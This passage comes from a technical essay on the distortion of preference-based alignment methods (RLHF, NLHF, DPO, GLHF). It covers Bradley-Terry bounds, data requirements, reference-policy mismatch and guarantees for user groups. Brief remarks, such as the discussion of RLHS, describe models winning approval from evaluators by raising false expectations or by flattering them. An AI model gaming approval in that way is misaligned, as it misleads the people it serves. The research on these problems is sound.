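U(π) ≥ U(q)/D(β) − (4λ/β) · (KL(q ‖ π_ref) − KL(π ‖ π_ref))

With β = 4.6 and λ = 0.01, a rival whose divergence is larger by 10 reduces the guarantee by 0.087. For the answer discussed earlier, which the reference policy gives with probability e^(−200), the reduction can be about 1.7, more than the whole range of utilities.

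### How much data the guarantee needs

So far the win rates have been exact. If each estimate is off by at most ε, the equilibrium for the estimated win rates still wins at least 1/2 − ε of its true comparisons with π*, and the argument gives

U(π) ≥ U(π*)/D(β) − 4ε/β.

An error of two percentage points in the win rates lowers average utility by at most 0.017 at β = 4.6, but can lower it by 0.08 at β = 1. When people choose more randomly, the guarantee with unlimited data is better, but developers need more data to approach it. Keeping 4ε/β the same when β falls from 4.6 to 1 takes roughly 21 times as many comparisons.

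Gölz and colleagues show that, with one comparison from each of n people, ε shrinks like 1/(μ√n), up to logarithmic factors and a smaller term, where μ is the probability of the least common response in the distribution that supplies the pairs. Quadrupling the number of people therefore roughly halves the error. Rare responses increase the error because few people see them, and pairs of two rare responses are rarer still. If developers draw both members of each pair evenly from ten responses, any particular pair comes up in 2% of draws. With 10,000 people, each pair gets about 200 comparisons, which gives a typical error of about 3.5 percentage points for a close contest.

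Collecting more comparisons from each person improves the bound only until the number per person, d, reaches about 1/μ², or 100 in this example. The model allows one person's answers to be strongly related, so beyond that point only new people reliably add information.

Brodkey and colleagues reduce the number of comparisons needed by choosing pairs according to which responses the policy is likely to produce. Their algorithm updates a policy after each comparison. It can serve several groups at once, but if the whole population forms one group, it has the same aim as NLHF. For each new person, it draws one response from the current policy and the other uniformly at random from the remaining responses. With m responses, the number of comparisons needed for a given error then grows in proportion to m − 1, up to smaller terms, whereas drawing all pairs equally often makes it grow with the number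 of pairs, m(m − 1)/2. For 100 responses, these numbers are 99 and 4,950. This works because the proof depends only on how the policy performs against alternatives, so the algorithm can largely avoid comparing two responses that the policy hardly ever produces.

Even with this improvement, the proven bounds require a lot of data. For ten responses, a uniform reference policy, a KL radius of 0.5 and β = 4.6, the bound of Brodkey and colleagues limits the further loss in average utility to 0.026 with 95% confidence, given a million comparisons. With 10,000 comparisons the limit is 0.27, and the bound guarantees nothing unless the best permitted policy has an average utility above 0.64. Actual errors may be much smaller, since the bound covers the worst case at every step.

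These figures are for a single prompt. When developers have as few comparisons per prompt as OpenAI had for InstructGPT, they have to rely on a preference model that generalises from other prompts. Neither proof accounts for the errors this introduces.

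## The worst case for reward-based training

Unlike NLHF, RLHF does not ensure that its policy wins at least half of its comparisons with the best permitted policy. The response with the highest Borda score has done well on average against the responses in the data but may lose to the best one. Gölz and colleagues calculate how much worse this can make RLHF's policy when people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model. Their results for RLHF also hold for DPO.

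### Without a KL constraint

If nothing keeps the trained policy near the reference policy, RLHF always gives the response with the highest Borda score. Let b be that response, and let s be the response with the highest average utility. Let V be the average utility of the opponents in the data, weighted by how often each appears.

The proof for NLHF applied the straight-line bound on win rates once, to the policy and its benchmark. Here we know nothing about the direct contest between b and s, so the proof has to compare each of them with the opponents in the data. The bound for b, and its mirror image for s, are

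Borda(b) − 1/2 ≤ (β/4) · U(b) − c · V

Borda(s) − 1/2 ≥ c · U(s) − (β/4) · V,

with c = σ(β) − 1/2 as before. Since b has the higher score, the two combine into

c · U(s) ≤ (β/4) · U(b) + (β/4 − c) · V.

The last step is to bound V from above. Borda scores average one half, so b scores at least one half, and the first inequality then gives V ≤ D(β) · U(b). Substituting this gives U(s)/U(b) ≤ D(β)². One factor of D(β) comes from the step from b to the opponents, and the other from the step from the opponents to s.

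Gölz and colleagues also prove a lower bound for RLHF, which is D(β) times a factor that always exceeds 1 and approaches 2 as β grows. The worst-case distortions are then:

| β | NLHF | RLHF, at least | RLHF, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.12 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 1.31 | 1.45 | 1.72 |
| 4.6 | 2.35 | 3.15 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 8.0 | 25 |

For large β, the lower bound is close to β and the upper bound is close to β²/4, so the true value could be far from either. RLHF is worse than NLHF at every β, but only barely when people choose very randomly.

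The lower bound comes from a population in which a poor response does slightly better than a good one against a third response that dominates the data. Here is a version for β = 4.6, with a good response G, a frequent response F and a weak response W:

| Share of people | G | F | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.5% | 0.57 | 1 | 0 |
| 8.1% | 1 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 81.4% | 0 | 0 | 0.051 |
| **Average utility** | 0.141 | 0.105 | 0.046 |

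Suppose F makes up 99% of the responses drawn for comparison. A response's Borda score is then close to its win rate against F. W wins 50.1% of its comparisons with F and G wins just under 50%, so RLHF chooses W, even though G's average utility is 3.1 times W's. G would win 54% of comparisons with W, but the two are rarely compared. A maximal lottery chooses F 98% of the time and achieves about three quarters of G's average utility.

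The same bounds apply to IPO, a method that skips the reward model and maximises the average win rate directly. Gölz and colleagues point out that, without a constraint, IPO is equivalent to RLHF and DPO.

These bounds leave out an advantage that RLHF has when data is limited. RLHF has to estimate only each response's average win rate, whereas NLHF has to estimate the win rate for each pair. In the earlier example of 10,000 people and ten equally common responses, each response appears in about 2,000 comparisons. The typical error is about 1.1 percentage points for an average win rate, compared with 3.5 for a single pair.

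### With a KL constraint

The upper bound for RLHF relies on the chosen response having a Borda score of at least one half. A KL constraint can make this impossible, because all the responses the constraint allows may lose badly to one it rules out. Gölz and colleagues prove that RLHF's distortion can then grow exponentially in β.

Their construction has three responses. This version, again for β = 4.6, has a good response G, a niche response N that only a small minority wants, and a frequent response F:

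| Share of people | G | N | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98.5% | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1.5% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Average utility** | 0.099 | 0.015 | 0.985 |

F is by far the best response, but suppose the reference policy gives it with probability only e^(−200) and splits the rest evenly between G and N. Let the KL radius be log 2, or about 0.69. A policy within this radius can move all of N's probability to G, or all of G's to N, but it can't give F more than about 0.4% of the time. The important choice is therefore between G and N, and G's average utility is 6.6 times N's.

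Now suppose F makes up 99.9% of the responses drawn for comparison. Nearly all of the reward model's data on G and N then comes from comparisons with F, which both usually lose. N wins 2.5% of these comparisons and G wins 2.3%, so N gets the higher reward.

This happens because the choice curve is almost flat when one option is much better than the other. Someone in the majority picks G over F 1.6% of the time and N over F 1.0% of the time, so their preference for G over N shows up as a difference of 0.57 percentage points. Someone in the minority picks N over F 99% of the time and G over F half the time, a difference of 49 points. One person in the minority therefore has as much influence on the order of G and N as 86 people in the majority, but the majority is only 66 times as large as the minority.

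RLHF then answers N in 97% of cases, and the best permitted policy has 5.5 times RLHF's average utility. This ratio approaches 6.6 as F becomes even rarer under the reference policy. NLHF uses the direct comparison between G and N, which G wins 60 to 40, so it almost always answers G.

In the proof, the minority's share is 10/(10 + e^β) and the majority values G at 1/β, which makes the ratio of the two average utilities

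U(G)/U(N) = e^β/(10β).

That is 220 at β = 10 and about 22,000 at β = 15. At β = 4.6 it is only 2.2, less than NLHF's worst case, so the example above uses different numbers. The exponential growth is alarming mainly if people choose very reliably. The full proof also replaces F with at least 4e^β equally common copies (about 400 at β = 4.6), so no single response has to dominate the data.

NLHF's advantage in this example also requires an unrealistic amount of data. Only one comparison in two million pairs G with N, so a developer would need many millions of comparisons for this one prompt to measure the win rate directly. With less data, NLHF would depend on a preference model's estimate for a pair that nobody had compared.

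### When developers favour certain pairs

So far, the two responses in each comparison have been drawn independently from the same distribution. If developers can instead favour particular pairs, no function of β bounds RLHF's distortion.

Gölz and colleagues prove this with a chain of responses and three groups of equal size. Everyone values the first response at 1/3. To make the next response, they take the group that likes the current one most and reduce its utility to zero. Each of the other two groups gains slightly less than half of what that group lost. With β = 4.6, the chain begins:

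| Response | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Average utility | Win rate against the previous response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.333 | – |
| 2 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.326 | 50.7% |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.308 | 51.9% |
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.270 | 54.3% |
| 5 | 0 | 0.52 | 0.23 | 0.250 | 52.2% |

Each response beats the one before it but is worse on average. This again happens because the choice curve flattens, so one large loss lowers the win rate less than two moderate gains raise it.

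If almost all comparisons are between neighbours in the chain, the fitted rewards rise from each response to the next, and unconstrained RLHF always gives the last one. That response's average utility approaches zero as the chain gets longer, but slowly. A chain of five responses loses a quarter of the original average utility, and by a rough calculation a tenfold loss takes between 250 and 300 responses. NLHF's guarantee of D(β) still holds for such data.

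Ranking several responses and splitting the ranking into pairs, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, does not cause this problem by itself. If the responses are independent samples, any two of them are also independent. The chain is more like the comparisons a developer makes when testing each new version of a model mainly against the previous one.

Gölz and colleagues raise a similar concern about Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. The site ranks models by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the votes, and it compares new and highly ranked models more often than others. Under some sampling patterns of this kind, the top-ranked model could be worse than another by an arbitrarily large factor. Gölz and colleagues do not show that the site's actual pattern has this effect.

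### Mismatch between the data and the reference policy

Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* that the exponential loss comes from a mismatch between the distribution that generated the comparisons and the reference policy, and that disagreement between people is not enough to cause it. The example with G, N and F has such a mismatch, because one response makes up almost all of the data but is almost absent from the reference policy.

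They analyse RLHF with reward clipping, which keeps rewards within a fixed limit. They measure the mismatch between the comparison data and the reference policy by B, an upper bound on the log of the ratio of a response's probability in the former to its probability under the latter. They prove matching upper and lower bounds for several ranges of the KL penalty's strength. In a range they consider representative, the distortion is of order βB, up to logarithmic factors. If the two distributions are the same, the distortion is of order β, so RLHF is optimal up to a constant factor.

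This is compatible with the exponential result. In the example above, F's log ratio is about 200. The general proof requires the reference policy's probability for F to be below e^(−2e^β), so B grows exponentially with β. A distortion of order βB allows an exponential loss in that case but rules it out when B is small.

Two of the earlier negative results, both for rewards without clipping, do not depend on this kind of mismatch. Gölz and colleagues note that their lower bound for unconstrained RLHF, which approaches β, also applies when the comparisons come from the reference policy. For large β, this is twice NLHF's worst case, which is still consistent with "optimal up to a constant". The second result is the chain of responses. Its reference policy is uniform and its responses appear about equally often in the data, so no log ratio exceeds about log 2, but the loss still has no limit.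 Matching how often each response appears does not help if developers pair the responses badly.

A summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* for general readers describes the loss from a mismatch as relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme, but long answers can easily produce an extreme log ratio. This is because a language model writes in tokens (words or parts of words), and their log ratios add up. Suppose another model wrote a 200-token answer, and the reference policy gives each token 70% of the probability that the other model gave it. The log ratio for the whole answer is 200 × log(1/0.7), or about 71. With β = 4.6, βB is about 330, so the guarantee is roughly 1/330 of the best average utility, which is almost worthless.

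This calculation may be too pessimistic, because it treats every wording as a separate response. If people care only about an answer's content, one could group wordings of the same answer, and two models might have fairly similar probabilities of producing a response from each group. The bound would then be much more useful, but someone would have to decide which wordings count as the same answer.

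### How large the mismatch is in practice

Some developers come close to the matched case. For InstructGPT, OpenAI took most of the compared answers from models it had trained on human demonstrations, and it started reinforcement learning from a model of that kind. A developer who collects comparisons of answers sampled from the reference policy and then trains that policy starts with little mismatch.

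Reusing an existing dataset is cheaper but can create a large mismatch between the distribution of its answers and that of the reference policy. Rafailov and colleagues expected developers to reuse datasets with DPO. If the model that produced a dataset's answers is unavailable, they recommend first training the reference policy on the preferred answers to reduce this mismatch. This makes the preferred answers more likely under the reference policy but does not directly do the same for the rejected ones.

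*Beyond Importance Sampling* (2026) is a recent example of reuse. It trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small Alibaba model, on 43,835 prompts from a comparison dataset that Anthropic published in 2022. The rewards came from an existing OpenAssistant reward model. That reward model is older than Qwen2.5, so its training data cannot have included Qwen2.5's answers. In such a case, the size of B depends on how unlikely the older answers in that data are under Qwen2.5.

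A good match at the start can also worsen during training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that a policy trained to earn high rewards may start to produce answers that were rare or absent in the comparison data, and the reward model may misjudge them. Besides strengthening the KL penalty, developers can collect new comparisons of the current policy's answers and use them to correct the rewards.

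The prompts may differ as well. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) separates a mismatch in prompts from a mismatch in the policies that answer them. The distortion results fix a single prompt, so they cover only the mismatch in policies. A reward model fitted to comparisons about cooking could perform badly on legal questions even if the same policy wrote all the answers.

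*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) gives a related condition. It bounds the difference between a method called CPO and a constrained version of RLHF. The bound is small only if, among other conditions, the reference policy does not give the answers in the dataset extremely low probability.

Developers may also deliberately depart from independent sampling to learn more from each label. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) studies how to choose the pairs. Choosing them well can save money, but the chain of responses is a reason to check that they are not mostly neighbours. Including some pairs drawn at random from the reference policy would give developers direct evidence about the responses the policy actually has to choose between.

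## The assumptions behind the guarantees

NLHF is guaranteed to achieve at least 1/D(β) of the best average utility no matter how developers choose the pairs, but this guarantee depends on several assumptions about people, data and models.

### Utilities between 0 and 1

The proof averages utilities over people, which makes sense only if a utility of 0.5 means the same for everyone. It also uses the fact that utilities lie between 0 and 1. Since they differ by at most 1, the choice curve stays above the straight line with slope c. Since none are negative, the terms in the bound can be enlarged without making it invalid.

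The guarantee fails if there is no limit on how much people can have at stake. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives an example in which 70% of people value an option at 1 and 30% value it at −M, while everyone values the alternative at 0. With β = 1, the option wins more than 51% of comparisons however large M is. RLHF and NLHF both choose it, although its average utility, 0.7 − 0.3M, falls without limit as M grows.

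The choice of zero is a subtler problem, because comparisons depend only on differences in utility. In the population behind the limit D(β), 18.7% value response a at 1 and everything else at 0, while the rest of the population value a at 0 and everything else at 0.1. On average, a is 2.3 times as good as the other responses. Adding 0.9 to every utility of the second group keeps all utilities between 0 and 1 and leaves every win rate unchanged. But a now averages 0.919 and the other responses 0.813, so a is only 1.13 times as good, even though the difference between the averages is still 0.106.

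A ratio is therefore meaningful only if its zero point is meaningful. Aouad and colleagues define zero as the utility of an "outside option" that everyone values equally, which for a chatbot could be getting no answer. But some answers are worse than none and would have negative utility, which the proof for NLHF does not allow.

A guarantee about differences avoids this problem, and we can derive one from the same property of the equilibrium. If a policy wins at least half of its comparisons with the best permitted policy, the average loss from using it is largest when a share q of people would gain 1 from switching to the best policy and everyone else would lose a smaller amount ε, with q and ε set so that the two policies tie. The loss is then q − (1 − q)ε. Its maximum is 0.02 for β = 1, 0.20 for β = 4.6 and 0.32 for β = 10, and it approaches 0.5 as β grows. So at β = 4.6, NLHF loses at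 most a fifth of the utility scale on average, wherever each person's zero is set. This bound is more informative than the ratio when good answers are common, but it guarantees nothing if the best policy itself averages only 0.1.

### The same β for everyone

The shared β links choices to a common scale of utility. Someone who picks their favourite 99% of the time is treated as having more at stake than someone who picks it 61% of the time, but the first person may just be more careful. Choices reveal only the product of β and the difference in utility, as Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) point out in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*.

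Suppose people have different values of β, between β_min and β_max. A person with a low β chooses exactly like someone with β_max whose utilities are proportionally smaller. The proof applies to these shrunken utilities, so NLHF keeps a distortion of at most D(β_max), but for a weighted average in which consistent people count more. For the ordinary average, the same argument gives the weaker bound

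(β_max/4) / (σ(β_min) − 1/2).

If β ranges from 2.3 to 9.2 (half to twice the usual 4.6), the bound rises from 2.35 to 5.6. If some people click at random, there is no bound, because their comparisons contain no information about what they want.

Researchers have tried to model such differences. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) mentions MixDPO, a variant of DPO that learns how sensitivity to preferences varies across the population. An earlier algorithm, from *Adaptive Sampling for Heterogeneous Rank Aggregation from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2021), finds the most accurate user and relies on that user's answers. This requires less data when there is one true ranking, but when people disagree, it would let whoever answers most consistently decide the ranking.

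The exact shape of the choice curve matters less. The proof works for any curve that treats the two responses symmetrically and rises ever more slowly as the difference in utility grows. The curve's slope at zero, divided by its height above one half at a difference of 1, then replaces D(β). For the cumulative normal curve, another common choice, this value is 1.89 if people again pick a worthless response over a perfect one 1% of the time. But if people cannot notice differences of 0.1 or less, a response worth 0.1 to everybody ties with a worthless one, and the ratio guarantee fails.

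When people never make mistakes, the classical results apply again, including the infinite distortion of maximal lotteries. But D(β) grows slowly. Even if people picked the worthless response only once in a million comparisons, β would be 13.8 and D(β) would be 6.9. The real β is hard to measure without knowing how far apart the utilities are. In the small retest experiment described earlier, people seemed to pick their favourite about 80% of the time. That fits β = 4.6 if the typical difference in utility was 0.3, but β = 14 if it was 0.1.

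Errors that people share do not average out. *RLHS* (2025) studies evaluators who judge an answer by the consequences they expect it to have. A model can then win approval by raising false expectations. The paper proposes simulating the outcome first so that evaluators can judge with hindsight. In its experiments, this served users' underlying utility better than immediate feedback did.

If shared errors shift a policy's apparent average utility by at most δ, NLHF guarantees

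U(π) ≥ U(π*)/D(β) − δ · (1 + 1/D(β)).

With δ = 0.1 and β = 4.6, the last term is 0.14, and the bound guarantees nothing unless the best average utility exceeds 0.34, even with more data of the same kind.

### One anonymous comparison per person

NLHF's guarantee holds however many comparisons each person makes, but the claim that no rule can do better assumes one anonymous comparison per person. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) likewise concludes that developers cannot learn average utility from anonymous preferences. Developers can sometimes learn it from richer data.

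**Repeating a question.** Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, study how often each person must compare the same pair before developers can rank options by average utility. They assume that β is known and that a person's repeated answers are independent. The necessary and sufficient number of repetitions grows like log(1/Δ), where Δ is the smallest gap in average utility between two options.

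The obvious method is to estimate each person's utility difference from their answers, limit it to the range from −1 to 1, and average over people. For someone whose true difference is 1, the limit cuts off overestimates but keeps underestimates. With d repetitions this can create an error of order 1/√d, which remains however many people take part, so the method needs about 1/Δ² repetitions. One of Aiyer and Shao's better methods counts the number of times W that x wins and uses the estimate

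(H_W − H_(d−W)) / β, where H_k = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k and H_0 = 0.

If p is the person's probability of choosing x, the true difference in utility is

u(x) − u(y) = (1/β) · Σ (p^k − (1 − p)^k)/k,

summed over k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The expected value of the estimate is exactly the first d terms of this series, and the missing terms shrink exponentially as d grows.

They shrink slowly when β is large. In the earlier example with β = 4.6, a person with ten times as much at stake as another had only about four times the influence on the win rate. With ten comparisons each, the ratio is 6.1, and with a hundred it is 9.5. Few people would answer one question a hundred times, and those who did would remember their earlier answers. Aiyer and Shao also describe a randomised method that asks most people only a few times and gives extra weight to the rare longer series, so that the average number of repetitions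 stays constant as Δ shrinks. Even a few repetitions may be hard to get. Chatbot Arena's January 2024 dataset had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, fewer than three each on average.

A 50–50 split between two responses can mean that everyone is indifferent or that two halves of the population hold strong opposite views. Halpern and colleagues explain that one comparison per person cannot distinguish these cases. Two comparisons per person are enough if, as assumed earlier, utilities are weighted sums of known features. This holds whether people follow the Bradley-Terry model or choose without errors. Asking people to pick the best of three responses also identifies the distribution of preferences almost completely, if each person has hidden utilities and further structural conditions hold.

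*Comparison-Based Choices* (2017) discusses evidence that people choosing among three options pick one more often when it is a compromise between the other two than when it is at one extreme. A method that assumes fixed utilities would treat this effect as a real preference. Developers could also let annotators declare a tie. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines whether conflicting labels reflect lasting differences between people or answers that a forced choice hides.

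People tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference. Echenique and colleagues use response times to estimate average utility from a single choice by each anonymous person. They use the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which noisy evidence accumulates until it reaches a boundary, b for one option or −b for the other. The evidence drifts towards the preferred option at a speed v equal to the difference in utility. The probability of choosing that option is σ(2bv), so choices follow a Bradley-Terry model with β = 2b. With β = 4.6, a decision takes an average of 5.3 units of time for someone who is indifferent and 2.3 for someone whose utilities differ by 1.

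The method multiplies each choice, coded as +1 or −1, by a weight that depends on the response time. Very fast choices get large weights. For any utility difference v, the product's expected value is exactly v, so the average over people converges to the average utility difference. The boundary can be estimated from the fastest choices. If utilities are weighted sums of known features, the same approach finds the best response among many, and its distortion is 1 with unlimited data.

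All this assumes that everyone has the same boundary, which is again the assumption of a common β. A cautious person takes longer and makes fewer mistakes, so estimates of how strongly they feel could be wrong. The recorded time also includes reading. Echenique and colleagues discuss how to allow for time not spent deciding, but with two long answers, reading may take up most of the recorded time, and it will vary with the text and the reader.

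The test used 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller reward today and a larger one up to a year later. With 5,000 choices, the estimated preferences had a cosine similarity of about 0.998 with the average of the participants' individually fitted preferences, where 1 means the same direction. Using choices alone, without response times, gave 0.993 to 0.994. The improvement is real but small, and the options were much shorter than a chatbot's answers. Standard datasets for training language models also do not record response times.

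*Time will tell* (2018) makes weaker assumptions, mainly that people decide faster when the difference in utility is larger. Suppose people choose x more often than y, and count the choices made up to each moment. If the count for y never overtakes the count for x, we can infer that x has the higher utility, though not how much higher, without knowing how the noise is distributed.

### Any answer to any prompt

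Gölz and colleagues treat each prompt separately, as if training could change a model's answers to one prompt without affecting the others. The proof's central inequality still holds if we average both sides over prompts, so the guarantee extends to average utility across prompts. A model could meet this average guarantee and still serve people badly on some topics.

The harder condition is that the set of possible policies must contain mixtures of its members. Language models with a fixed design do not satisfy it, because averaging the parameters of two models does not average their behaviour. If the trained policy therefore wins only a share w of its comparisons in the worst case, the proof gives

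U(π) ≥ U(π*)/D(β) − (4/β) · (1/2 − w).

In a cycle like the one in the running example, a model that can give only one answer does best by always choosing A, which wins 40% of comparisons against C. At β = 4.6, the restriction to one answer lowers the guarantee by 0.087. A developer could restore the mixtures by keeping several trained models and picking one at random for each conversation.

Errors in the estimated win rates weaken the guarantee in the same way, by an amount that depends on the preference model's average error when it compares the trained policy's responses with those of the best policy. The model's accuracy on ordinary test data may be a poor guide to this error, because training favours responses that the preference model overrates.

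### Guarantees under other assumptions

The metric approach aims to keep people's average distance from the response small. Gölz and colleagues report that Goyal and Sarmasarkar have shown that Bradley-Terry choices also reduce the distortion of specific voting rules in this setting. The reduction is smaller than for general utilities, because many rules already have constant distortion under the metric approach's strong assumption about preferences.

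A guarantee about distance also does not imply the same guarantee about utility. Suppose utility is 1 minus distance, and a rule always chooses a response whose average distance is at most twice that of the best response. If the best response has an average distance of 0.1, its average utility is 0.9, and the rule's choice has an average utility of at least 0.8. If the best average distance is 0.5, the rule can reduce average utility from 0.5 to zero.

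*Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik, 2026) describes each response and each person by d non-negative numbers that add up to 1, with one number per feature. A response's numbers measure how much of each feature it has, and a person's numbers measure how much each feature matters to them. To get a person's utility for a response, multiply the two numbers for each feature and add up the products. The paper also assumes that people report complete and truthful rankings, and that the responses are varied enough for some mixture of them to match each person's priorities.

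The distortion then depends on d, however many responses there are:

| Type of rule | Can the rule see the features? | Distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised | Yes | of order √d |
| Randomised | No | at most of order d |
| Deterministic | Yes | between order d² and order d³ |

The deterministic rule with the d³ guarantee shortlists the response that has the most of each feature, then picks the one that the most people rank first among those shortlisted. Every person gives some feature a weight of at least 1/d, and the response shortlisted for that feature scores at least 1/d on it, so each person values some shortlisted response at 1/d² or more. The winner is the favourite of at least 1/d of the people, so the average utility is at least 1/d³.

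Unlike classical bounds based on the number of responses, these bounds do not get worse when someone adds copies of a response. They are useful only if a few features explain what people want, since √d is 5 for 25 features but 64 for an embedding with 4,096 numbers. Ordinary embeddings also contain negative numbers, so developers would have to transform them first. Having features does not remove the earlier limit for Bradley-Terry choices either, because Echenique and colleagues note that a linear model with enough features can reproduce the population behind D(β).

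**Symmetry.** Aouad and colleagues assume instead that people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average. For any two responses x and y, each person who likes x relative to y more than average is balanced by someone who likes it less by the same amount. If x and y have equal average utility, the probabilities that these two people choose x add up to 1, so x wins exactly half the time overall. Raising the average utility of x raises everyone's probability of choosing it, so the majority always prefers the response with the higher average utility.

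Under this assumption there are no cycles, and the response with the highest average utility is the Condorcet winner, so NLHF without a penalty has a distortion of 1. Aouad and colleagues show that ordinary reward modelling can still go wrong. Their sign estimator replaces the usual loss with one that counts the comparisons that the reward function puts in the wrong order. With unlimited data and a flexible enough reward function, the estimator ranks responses by average utility. If utilities are weighted sums of features and the data distribution meets a further condition, its error shrinks like n^(−1/3) for n comparisons, so halving the error takes eight times as much data instead of the usual four times.

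They also tested it on simulated users calibrated to real people, without imposing symmetry. The angle between the estimated and true average preferences fell from 63° to 41°, and the share of comparisons on which the two differed fell from 12% to 8%.

The drawback of assuming symmetry is that it rules out the most worrying populations, in which a small group has far more at stake than everyone else. The paper's example with 70% of people at 1 and 30% at −M is one such population. The paper uses it to criticize RLHF, but the sign estimator would also choose the harmful option, because that option wins a narrow majority of comparisons.

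### Is average utility the right target?

Even a perfect guarantee would be of little use if average utility from stated preferences were the wrong goal. People may prefer answers that flatter or mislead them, and averages allow large gains for some to outweigh serious harm to others. Halpern and colleagues compare a response that gives everyone a utility of 2 with one that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. Both averages are 2, but the product of people's utilities is higher for the first response, and many people would consider it fairer.

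Gölz and colleagues reply that high average utility is "necessary, but not sufficient" for a population with diverse preferences. There is a good argument for this when utilities are not negative, because neither the worst-off person's utility nor the geometric mean, which ranks responses in the same order as the product of utilities, can exceed the average. A policy with a very low average therefore also does badly by these fairer standards. The reply is weaker for small losses in average utility, since someone who cares about fairness may accept a somewhat lower average to protect a minority.

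It also does not address the concern about flattery. If annotators systematically reward answers that are bad for them, a policy that serves them well may score poorly on the utilities inferred from their choices. In that case, a high average on those utilities is not even necessary for a policy to be good.

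## Minorities, groups of users and several answers at once

A policy can have the highest possible average utility and still give a minority nothing. If 51% of people prefer response A to every alternative, A is the Condorcet winner and NLHF always answers A, whatever the other 49% prefer. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a near-tie like this to criticise both methods, since RLHF without a penalty also always gives the majority's choice when there are only two responses.

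Average utility can hide a policy's failure to serve a minority. Suppose 80% of people value A at 0.8 and B at 0.4, while the other 20% value A at 0 and B at 1. A has the higher average utility, 0.64 against 0.52, and with β = 4.6 it wins 69% of comparisons. NLHF always answers A and has a distortion of 1, but a fifth of the population always gets an answer they value at 0. A policy could serve these people better if its answer could depend on who was asking, if it could give more than one answer, or if it varied its answers in proportion to each answer's support.

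### A guarantee for every group

Chatbots with user accounts often have information about the user, such as settings or saved instructions. Brodkey and colleagues use this information in groupwise learning from human feedback (GLHF). Developers name groups in advance, and the policy may answer differently depending on which groups a user belongs to. On average within each group, no fixed lottery (a single distribution over responses for all members) should beat the policy by more than a small margin.

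Developers could run NLHF separately on each group only if the groups did not overlap. A woman over 45 may belong to two groups, but the policy can use only one distribution for her. Treating every combination of memberships as a separate group would solve this, but ten groups can produce 1,024 combinations, many with very little data.

GLHF instead keeps a "specialist" for each group, which consists of a distribution over responses and a weight. For each new user, the algorithm takes these steps:

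1. It mixes the distributions of the specialists for the user's groups, with more influence for those with larger weights. The mixture π is the current policy for this user.
2. It draws one response from π and another at random from the rest, and the user picks one.
3. If a beats b, a scores π(b)/(π(a) + π(b)) and b scores −π(a)/(π(a) + π(b)). All other responses score zero.
4. Each specialist for the user's groups multiplies its probability of each response by e^(η · score), where η is a step size, and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the new distribution is too far from the reference policy, the algorithm replaces it with the nearest permitted one.
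5. The weight of each of these specialists rises if its old distribution had a positive average score and falls if it had a negative one.

The step sizes shrink as data accumulate, and the final policy is the average of the policies from all rounds.

Suppose the mixture gives specialists A, B and C weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, and B beats A. B then scores 0.71 and A scores −0.29, so the mixture's average score is 0.2 × 0.71 − 0.5 × 0.29, which is 0 apart from rounding. The average is always 0, so any weight one specialist gains comes from the others. A specialist that kept outscoring the mixture would soon hold almost all the weight, and the mixture would then be nearly the same as that specialist. This means no specialist can stay far ahead of the policy for long. A fixed lottery also cannot stay far ahead of its group's specialist for long, because the specialist keeps moving towards the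 responses that win. Together, these two facts limit how far any fixed lottery can outperform the policy within a group.

With m responses, K groups, a KL radius of τ and T comparisons, the limit for a group that makes up a share p of the population is of order

√((m − 1)(1 + τ + log K) / (T · p)),

apart from the confidence level and terms that grow very slowly with T. Since T · p is the expected number of users from the group, a group with 1% of the population needs about 100 times as many comparisons in total as the whole population does. The number of groups matters much less. For example, take ten responses, τ = 0.5, β = 4.6, six groups and a million comparisons. With 95% confidence, limited data then costs at most 0.03 in average utility for the whole population, 0.11 for a group with 10% of it and 0.36 for a group with 1%. Having 1,000 groups instead of six raises the figure for the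 10% group only to 0.15.

The earlier proof for NLHF then applies within each group, so with enough data every group's distortion is at most D(β) relative to the best fixed lottery for that group. The policy can beat this benchmark by treating members differently. Suppose half of a group gets utility 1 from A and 0 from B, and the other half the reverse. Any fixed lottery over A and B then gives an average utility of 0.5. A policy that can tell the two halves apart can give each the option it values, which yields an average utility of 1 and a distortion of 0.5.

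Guarantees for overlapping groups do not automatically extend to the whole population. Suppose three equally large sets of users all value answer A at 1 and answer B at 0. One group contains the first and second sets, and another contains the second and third. If a policy gives A to the second set and B to the other two, average utility is 1/2 in each group but only 1/3 in the population. Developers can avoid this by including the whole population as one of the groups.

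Brodkey and colleagues contrast GLHF with Group Robust Preference Optimization, an earlier method that minimises the largest training loss of any group. That protects the group with the largest loss but may leave the others far from the best they could have.

### Groups that share a favourite

The bound D(β) allows for any amount of disagreement within a group, and a group whose members agree gets a much better guarantee. Define a person's shortfall as their utility for their favourite response minus their utility for the answer they get. Two answers differ in shortfall by exactly as much as they differ in utility, so the straight-line bound from the NLHF proof also applies to shortfalls. If the policy wins at least half of its comparisons with the group's best fixed lottery, then

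average shortfall of the policy ≤ D(β) · average shortfall of the best fixed lottery.

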